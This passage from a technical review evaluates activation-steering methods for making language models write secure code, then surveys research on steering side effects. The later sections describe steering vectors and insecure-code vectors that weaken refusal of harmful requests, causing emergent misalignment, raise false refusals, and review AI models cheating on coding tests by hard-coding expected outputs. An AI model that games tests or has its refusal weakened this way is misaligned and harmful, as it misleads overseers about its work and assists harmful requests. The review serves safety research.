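$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If about half the programs are correct, chance agreement is about 50%, which gives the reported κ of 0.87. That is high, but the 6.6% disagreement rate is nearly as large as DuoSteer's average correctness gain on Llama, 7.5 points. The judge's errors would mostly cancel if it made the same mistakes with and without steering, but Yan and Yao don't report whether it did.

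The judge also applies a different standard from a unit test. Under its instructions, an unhandled edge case makes a program incorrect, but a missing dependency declaration is negligible. A `load` function that calls `json.loads` without importing `json` could therefore satisfy the judge but fail every test.

SecCodePLT has unit tests for three of the five flaws. Here are both measures of correctness, without steering and with DuoSteer, in percent:

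| Model and flaw | GPT-4.1 judge | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, cross-site scripting | 90.2 → 82.3 | 86.3 → 78.4 |
| Llama, code injection | 25.5 → 27.5 | 43.1 → 51.0 |
| Llama, unsafe deserialization | 58.8 → 94.1 | 62.7 → 88.2 |
| Qwen, cross-site scripting | 86.3 → 84.3 | 78.4 → 74.5 |
| Qwen, code injection | 29.4 → 41.2 | 35.4 → 52.1 |
| Qwen, unsafe deserialization | 45.1 → 49.0 | 38.0 → 56.9 |

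The tests and the judge agree on the direction of every change. On Llama, the tests confirm the loss of 7.9 points for cross-site scripting and a large gain for deserialization, though they put that gain at 25.5 points rather than the judge's 35.3. The judge didn't create DuoSteer's joint-score gains on Llama, because they remain when the test results replace the judge's. Scored this way, the gains are 36.4 points for cross-site scripting, 10.9 for code injection and 66.1 for deserialization.

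The tests themselves are flawed, since each task has only a few and they require an exact match with the expected output. Pass rates also depend heavily on who writes the tests. Dai and colleagues made their own for SecCodePLT, using a language model and the benchmark's reference solutions, and GPT-4o passed all of them on only 8.7% of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, passes the benchmark's own tests on 43% to 86% of tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

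There are no unit tests for path traversal or certificate validation, so the 19.6-point gain in correctness for certificate validation on Llama depends on the judge alone.

### What the joint score leaves open

Because C(1−V) multiplies two averages, it can differ from the share of programs that are both secure and correct. That share must lie between two limits:

$$\max(0,\; C - V) \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; \min(C,\; 1 - V)$$

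For unsteered Llama on cross-site scripting, C is 90.2% and V is 54.9%, so the true share is between 35.3% and 45.1%, while the joint score is 40.7%. Applying the same limits to all five flaws on Llama gives:

| Flaw | Unsteered: possible share | DuoSteer: possible share | Possible change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 40.0–67.1 | 31.4–61.4 | −35.7 to +21.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 35.3–45.1 | 78.4–82.4 | +33.3 to +47.1 |
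| Code injection | 0–25.5 | 0–27.5 | −25.5 to +27.5 |
| Certificate validation | 35.3–41.2 | 52.9–60.8 | +11.8 to +25.5 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 0–35.3 | 94.1 | +58.8 to +94.1 |

If the labels are right, DuoSteer increased the share of answers that are both secure and correct for three flaws, regardless of how much the secure answers and the correct answers overlap. For path traversal and code injection, the published rates are not enough to determine whether that share rose or fell. Yan and Yao have both labels for every program, so they could find out by counting the programs that are both secure and correct.

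Secure-pass@1, which Wendlinger and colleagues report, does make that count. Dai and colleagues consider it too strict, because a secure program with one small mistake scores the same as an empty function. Their alternative, SAFE@1, gives a vulnerable program zero and a secure program that passes a share $p$ of its tests

$$\frac{e^{p} - 1}{e - 1}$$

which is 0.38 for half the tests and 1 for all of them.

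The number of attempts can also change which method looks best. On CWEval, steered CodeLlama has a secure-pass@1 of 20.1%, compared with 13.1% for a comment asking for secure code. With ten attempts per task, the chance that at least one is both secure and correct is 41.7% with steering and 51.0% with the comment. The ranking also reverses for Mistral. Wendlinger and colleagues reasonably reply that ten attempts are of little use to a programmer who can't tell which one is good. But someone with good automatic tests might do better with the comment.

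### How much could be chance

Yan and Yao used a paired bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in DuoSteer's gains. They drew a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculated the gain over the unsteered model, and did this 10,000 times. The table gives the change in joint score, with 95% intervals:

| Flaw | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | −5.9 (−13.7 to +2.8) | +6.4 (−7.8 to +20.1) |
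| Cross-site scripting | +38.4 (+24.5 to +52.2) | +20.1 (+2.7 to +36.8) |
| Code injection | +4.7 (−3.3 to +12.0) | +13.8 (−2.5 to +30.8) |
| Certificate validation | +17.2 (−1.9 to +37.1) | +4.7 (−14.2 to +23.1) |
| Unsafe deserialization | +73.3 (+62.1 to +83.0) | +14.0 (−2.7 to +30.5) |

Yan and Yao count three significant gains on Llama, but the gain for certificate validation is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and its interval includes zero. On Qwen, only the gain for cross-site scripting is clearly significant. The settings were also tuned on the test questions, and the intervals don't account for that tuning.

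Qwen's results are more convincing together than separately. Treating the five flaws as independent, I get an average gain of 11.8 points with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 19. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although tuning could account for part of it.

The comparison between DuoSteer and the security vector alone matters most for deciding whether to use one vector or two, but it has no published uncertainty intervals. On Qwen, DuoSteer beats the security vector by 4.6 points on average, or about two programs per flaw.

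SCS-Code's intervals are much narrower, often less than a point either way, but they only measure variation between runs. Wendlinger and colleagues ran the same prompts ten times, so the intervals don't show how much the results would change with different tasks. That change could be large, since steered Llama wrote no secure programs for some kinds of flaw on CodeGuard+ and only secure ones for others. If the effect of steering varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), 91 prompts would give a margin of about 4 points either way. Llama's 3.2-point gain in secure-pass@1 would then not be clearly above zero.

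The DuoSteer abstract gives the average fall in V as 26.9 points instead of 26.1, probably by mistake. Counting the 1.9-point rise for certificate validation as a fall produces the 26.9 figure.

### Greedy and random decoding

DuoSteer's main results use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Most chat assistants pick tokens partly at random. Yan and Yao therefore repeated the Llama test with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, keeping the same steering settings:

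| Flaw | Greedy: joint score | Sampling: joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48.9 → 43.0 | 38.2 → 42.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 40.7 → 79.1 | 26.1 → 74.1 |
| Code injection | 12.5 → 17.2 | 6.3 → 14.4 |
| Certificate validation | 38.8 → 56.0 | 29.1 → 51.2 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 20.8 → 94.1 | 9.7 → 39.6 |

With sampling instead of greedy decoding, the steered model's deserialization score falls from 94.1 to 39.6, which is still about four times the unsteered score. Sampling also lowers the unsteered model's correctness on deserialization, from 58.8% to 23.5%. Anyone quoting the 94.1 should say that it depends on greedy decoding.

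For the other four flaws, the average gain is larger with sampling (20.5 points) than without it (13.6). This result is some of the best evidence for DuoSteer, because Yan and Yao didn't retune it for the new conditions. But they didn't repeat the test with the security vector alone, so the result doesn't show how much the second vector contributed.

### Why SCS-Code and DuoSteer can't be ranked

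Both teams tested Llama 3.1, which makes it tempting to compare SCS-Code's 52.9% on CodeGuard+ with DuoSteer's average of 57.9. Almost everything else about the two experiments differs:

| | SCS-Code | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | unfinished code from CodeGuard+ and CWEval | written requests from SecCodePLT |
| Languages | up to five | Python |
| Security check | CodeQL and SonarQube, or attack tests | CodeQL, for one flaw at a time |
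| Correctness check | unit tests | GPT-4.1, with some unit tests |
| Main measure | secure-pass@1 | C(1−V) |
| Vector | one for all flaws | a pair for each flaw |
| Strength | α = 1 throughout | best setting for each flaw |

Even on the same benchmark, the model version and test conditions can affect the score more than steering does. On CWEval, SCS-Code raised Llama 3.1's secure-pass@1 from 13.6% to 16.8%, but Peng and colleagues report 26.5% for the instruction-tuned version without steering. They also sampled at a higher temperature, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the test conditions.

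Yan and Yao's single-layer security vector can't fairly represent SCS-Code either, because it is derived from different examples and is specific to one flaw. A proper comparison would run both methods on the same Llama model and CWEval's Python tasks, with settings chosen beforehand on other questions.

### Small models and short tasks

All the models in the two main papers have between 7 and 16 billion parameters. Wendlinger and colleagues are confident that their findings carry over to larger models, because other research has found similar concepts in models of different sizes. They haven't tested this, and models with similar concepts may still respond differently to steering.

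Larger models still have the problem that steering is supposed to solve. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest version in each of seven model families wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest, but every family still wrote working code that failed the security tests. They tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of them reason before they answer, while the models in the steering experiments write the program directly. A vector averaged over the tokens of finished programs might have little effect, or an unexpected one, while a model is still planning in ordinary language. Users of closed models can't try DuoSteer because it needs access to individual attention heads.

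DuoSteer's tasks are short, self-contained Python functions. In a real project, whether a file path is safe may depend on a check in another file, and the single functions used to build the vector include no examples of such checks.

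## Effects on refusal and on cheating in coding tasks

The tests of SCS-Code and DuoSteer cover only the code that a steered model writes. A coding assistant also gets requests it should decline, and an always-on vector affects its responses to those too. No known study measures code security, functional correctness and refusal together in a steered model. The available evidence comes mostly from vectors built for other purposes.

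### Vectors for other traits

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) audited vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six chat models. The researchers used the same multiple-choice method as SCS-Code. They then sent the steered models harmful requests, some worded plainly and others to get around refusal, and had another model judge the answers.

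Depending on the vector, the share of harmful answers rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. With plainly worded requests, the change was usually under 15 points. A trait's name was a poor predictor of its effect. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models more compliant, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AIs made them refuse more.

The cosine between a vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor of the change in harmful answers. In five of the six models, the correlation between the two was between −0.92 and −0.95 for one type of wording. In Qwen2.5-7B, a cosine lower by 0.1 went with about 12.5 more harmful answers per 100 requests for each unit of steering strength. The figure was 3.7 for Llama 2 and 19.3 for the 32B Qwen model. The smallest model, with 3B parameters, showed no such relationship. Its p-value implies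 only about nine vectors per model, so these slopes are rough.

However, overlap with this one direction doesn't explain most of the effect. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from each vector, the average change in harmful answers shrank by only 15–25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. If vectors that oppose the known direction also tend to oppose the other refusal directions, the cosine would predict the damage well even though removing the overlap repairs little of it.

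The audit also found effects on harmless requests. In Qwen models, false refusals became rarer when the steering vector pointed against the refusal direction and much more common when it pointed along it. A security vector that points along the refusal direction might therefore lead a coding assistant to reject a harmless request for a tool that scans the user's own network. Measuring the cosine between a security vector and the refusal direction would be a first check that takes little compute, but it wouldn't rule out harm.

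### Removing the part that weakens refusal

Two members of the audit team later tried to find the harmful part of a vector by optimisation. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, introduced CAST, which learns a direction $\hat{r}$ of length one, removes it from the steering vector and restores the vector's original length:

$$\tilde{v} = v - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}v, \qquad v^{*} = \tilde{v}\,\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert \tilde{v}\rVert}$$

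If CAST learns the direction (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, −1) from the first steering example has a component of 1.0 along it. Removing that component leaves (2.4, −1.8), and rescaling the result to the original vector's length gives about (2.53, −1.90).

CAST chooses $\hat{r}$ by solving

$$\min_{\hat{r}}\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le 0$$

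The first term measures how much steering lowers the probability of words such as "cannot" in answers to harmful requests. The second measures how much the new vector's output differs from the original vector's on prompts about the target trait, with a small tolerance ε. The third measures any increase in refusal words on harmless requests. During training, the weight on each constraint rises when the vector violates it and falls when it satisfies it.

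Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the three traits and seven ways of presenting the requests, with the worst case in brackets:

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 (43.5) | 35.0 (63.5) | 33.6 (61.4) | 15.7 (29.5) |
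| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 (20.6) | 26.8 (59.5) | 18.8 (35.9) | 7.5 (20.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 (4.7) | 12.5 (51.2) | 10.8 (51.4) | 2.3 (8.3) |

After this change, the vectors kept 88% of their intended effect in the 14B Qwen model and slightly exceeded their original effect in the other two models. False refusals on borderline requests were at most 3.2 points above the rate without steering.

Li and Kasneci report that, averaged over the three traits, CAST never left the rate of harmful answers more than 4.6 points above the unsteered rate. For corrigibility alone, at the highest strength, Llama's rate still rose by 12.5 points under one type of attack with CAST, compared with 47.2 points with the original vector.

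Li and Kasneci use "separable" to mean that removing one direction can restore refusal while keeping most of the intended effect. They still describe the harmful part as "tightly entangled" with both the intended effect and appropriate refusal. When they dropped both constraints for Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the corrigibility score fell well below the unsteered model's. Their claim of separability is much weaker than Yan and Yao's claim that security and correctness are located in different heads.

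A vector for code security may need such treatment even if it seems unrelated to refusal. A vector for shorter answers seems equally unrelated, yet it raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers by an average of 8.0 points. CAST brought the rate to 12.3 points below the unsteered level. But a ready-made correction may not be enough. Removing the average of the three learned directions from a sycophancy vector cut its damage from 10.6 points to 4.7, while using a direction learned for that vector eliminated the damage.

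CAST doesn't repair every side effect. The original vectors lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 5.6 to 6.8 points at positive strength, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. Li and Kasneci didn't include a coding benchmark.

Researchers could apply the same approach to correctness by looking for a direction whose removal from a security vector restores working code and keeps the security gain. A single vector might then serve both aims without a second set of heads. Training would be harder than for refusal because a program can fail at any token, while refusal usually shows in the first few.

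### Vectors from secure and insecure code

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, a problem called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it after training GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* links it to features inside the model, including one for a "toxic persona".

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can cause the same problem. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the requests alone. The average difference in activations became the steering vector, which they added to the original model at four layers. They repeated the procedure with 6,000 secure answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests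 that received a coherent, harmful answer:

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | StrongREJECT (313 requests) | HEx-PHI (300 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.81 | 28.67 |
| Steered with the insecure-code vector | 23.32 | 35.33 |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.90 | 15.00 |
| Steered with the secure-code vector | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Insecure-code vectors also raised the rates in five other models. The rates rose most in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code model, reaching 57.5% and 62.0%. A vector that comes entirely from coding data can therefore weaken refusal on other topics. This is a reason to check for wider effects from reversed security vectors, like the one Wendlinger and colleagues used to make code less secure.

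The zeros for the secure-code vector are encouraging but limited evidence. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether this vector makes code more secure, and a vector that did nothing would also score zero. They used the same α for both vectors without giving them equal lengths, so the secure-code vector may have changed the model's activations less. This vector also differs from SCS-Code's, which is computed by contrasting secure and insecure snippets within one model. The experiment did not measure false refusals, and it could not show any improvement in refusal because the original model gave no harmful answers.

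The risk to refusal is clearer with fine-tuning, where training on secure code led the model to give harmful answers to 31 of the 313 requests in one set and 45 of the 300 in the other. Cao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal. Steering might therefore be a safer way to improve code security, if a vector that really improves security also leaves refusal intact.

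The exact rates are less certain than the contrast between the two vectors. In another experiment with the same model, layers, strength and 313 requests, the insecure-code vector produced 33.55% harmful answers instead of 23.32%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In a test at other layers, the rate reached 37.4% at α = 2.5. It fell to zero at α = 5 because the output was broken, with only four of the 313 answers coherent.

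In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code. A difference-in-means direction at the last layer separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy. Subtracting this direction reduced "code spillover" by 21 to 51 points. The term seems to mean code that appears in answers to unrelated questions, so the result doesn't show that the models' code became more secure.

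Syed also transferred directions from one model to another, which reduced spillover by up to 46 points. Random directions, used as a control, reduced it by about as much, so the effect was not specific to the transferred directions.

Research on emergent misalignment also shows that vectors with a low cosine similarity can have similar effects. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes two kinds of vector at the same layer that both cause misalignment, although their cosine similarity is only 0.04. The security and correctness vectors in Llama 3.1 could similarly be almost perpendicular and still have overlapping effects on the code.

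### Cheating on tests

Refusing harmful requests is a separate skill from writing correct code, but honesty and correctness go together when a model could cheat on its tests. In the running example, `load` must return `{"theme": "dark"}`. A model could ignore the stored data and write `return {"theme": "dark"}`. That function would pass the test and contain no vulnerability, so it would count as a success under secure-pass@1. A steering vector that encouraged such shortcuts could therefore appear to improve both security and correctness.

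ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, uses it to derive a "cheating direction" and subtracts this from the model's activations. On 103 tasks, steering only while the model read the prompt cut the cheating rate from 7.8% to 3.8%, and steering throughout cut it to 1.0%. But the share of tasks solved honestly fell from 23.3% to 12.6% and 13.5%, respectively. Steering prevented about four to seven cases of cheating and lost ten or eleven honest solutions.

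The thesis also reports results for the tasks on which the model was most likely to cheat. With steering on the prompt alone, the model never cheated on these tasks and solved 31.3% of them honestly, while with steering throughout, it cheated on 6.3% and solved 50% honestly. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 16 tasks, so the two settings may differ by just one case of cheating and three honest solutions.

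*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports a much better result with Qwen3.5-27B. Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of the altered problems and solved 75% of the originals. One vector, found by optimisation instead of averaging, reduced cheating to 0% and raised correct solutions to 82%. A single vector therefore improved both conduct and correctness, though its method was among the best of several. Written instructions alone reduced cheating to 2%, so steering had only a small advantage over a good prompt.

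The effect may also depend on the kind of task. *Breaking Bad* (2026) steered Gemma-4-31B with a direction for things "going badly", which came from the model's own stories. Steering against it lowered cheating on ImpossibleBench from 42% to 20%, steering along it raised cheating to 56%, and random steering made no significant difference. On a benchmark of knowledge work, however, steering did not change how often the model copied a competitor's work.

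*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a LessWrong post about Gemma-2-2B, reports a contrary result. The author trained a probe to distinguish cheating answers from honest ones, then subtracted the probe's direction at every token. On average, cheating didn't change according to one judge model, but fell by about nine points according to another, mainly because of one outlier. Steering with a separate direction, derived from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions, reduced cheating by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine conditions.

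This result is consistent with a gap between detecting a property and controlling it, but the evidence is weak. The suppression tests had 30 to 50 answers per condition, the two judges often disagreed, and the post carries an automated rejection notice from LessWrong. The probe may also have been poor. Related probes that read only the prompt did no better than chance in conditions missing from their training data, which suggests they had learned to recognise the scenario rather than the decision to cheat.

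### A test of all three outcomes

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, provide a model for broader testing. They apply five steering methods to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, targeting harmful answers, bias or hallucination. They then measure ten other behaviours, including sycophancy, reasoning and moral judgement. For a target score $y$, they define effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

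$$\frac{y_{\text{steered}} - y}{1 - y}$$

An increase from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. A second measure, entanglement, is how much the other behaviours shift. Siu and colleagues found that both depend on the combination of method, model and target, and that poor combinations can cause severe side effects. A security vector that leaves refusal intact in one model would therefore need to be retested in another. The benchmark covers 17 datasets, but none of them tests code generation.

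A similar test for code could use the chat version of Llama 3.1. Researchers would measure security and correctness with CWEval, refusal with a set of harmful requests, and false refusals with harmless coding questions about security. They would use the same vector and strength throughout and compare the results with those from a random vector of equal length. For DuoSteer, they would also need to test each vector alone, because the second could offset or add to the first one's effect on refusal.

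Another useful experiment would vary when steering starts. Cao and colleagues steered only on the prompt and the next three decoding steps, which was enough to produce harmful answers much later in the text. SCS-Code also steers on the prompt, so it could affect the decision to refuse before the model has written any code. Starting only when the model begins a program would probably protect that decision better, but it might make the code less secure, since models seem to settle a function's structure early.
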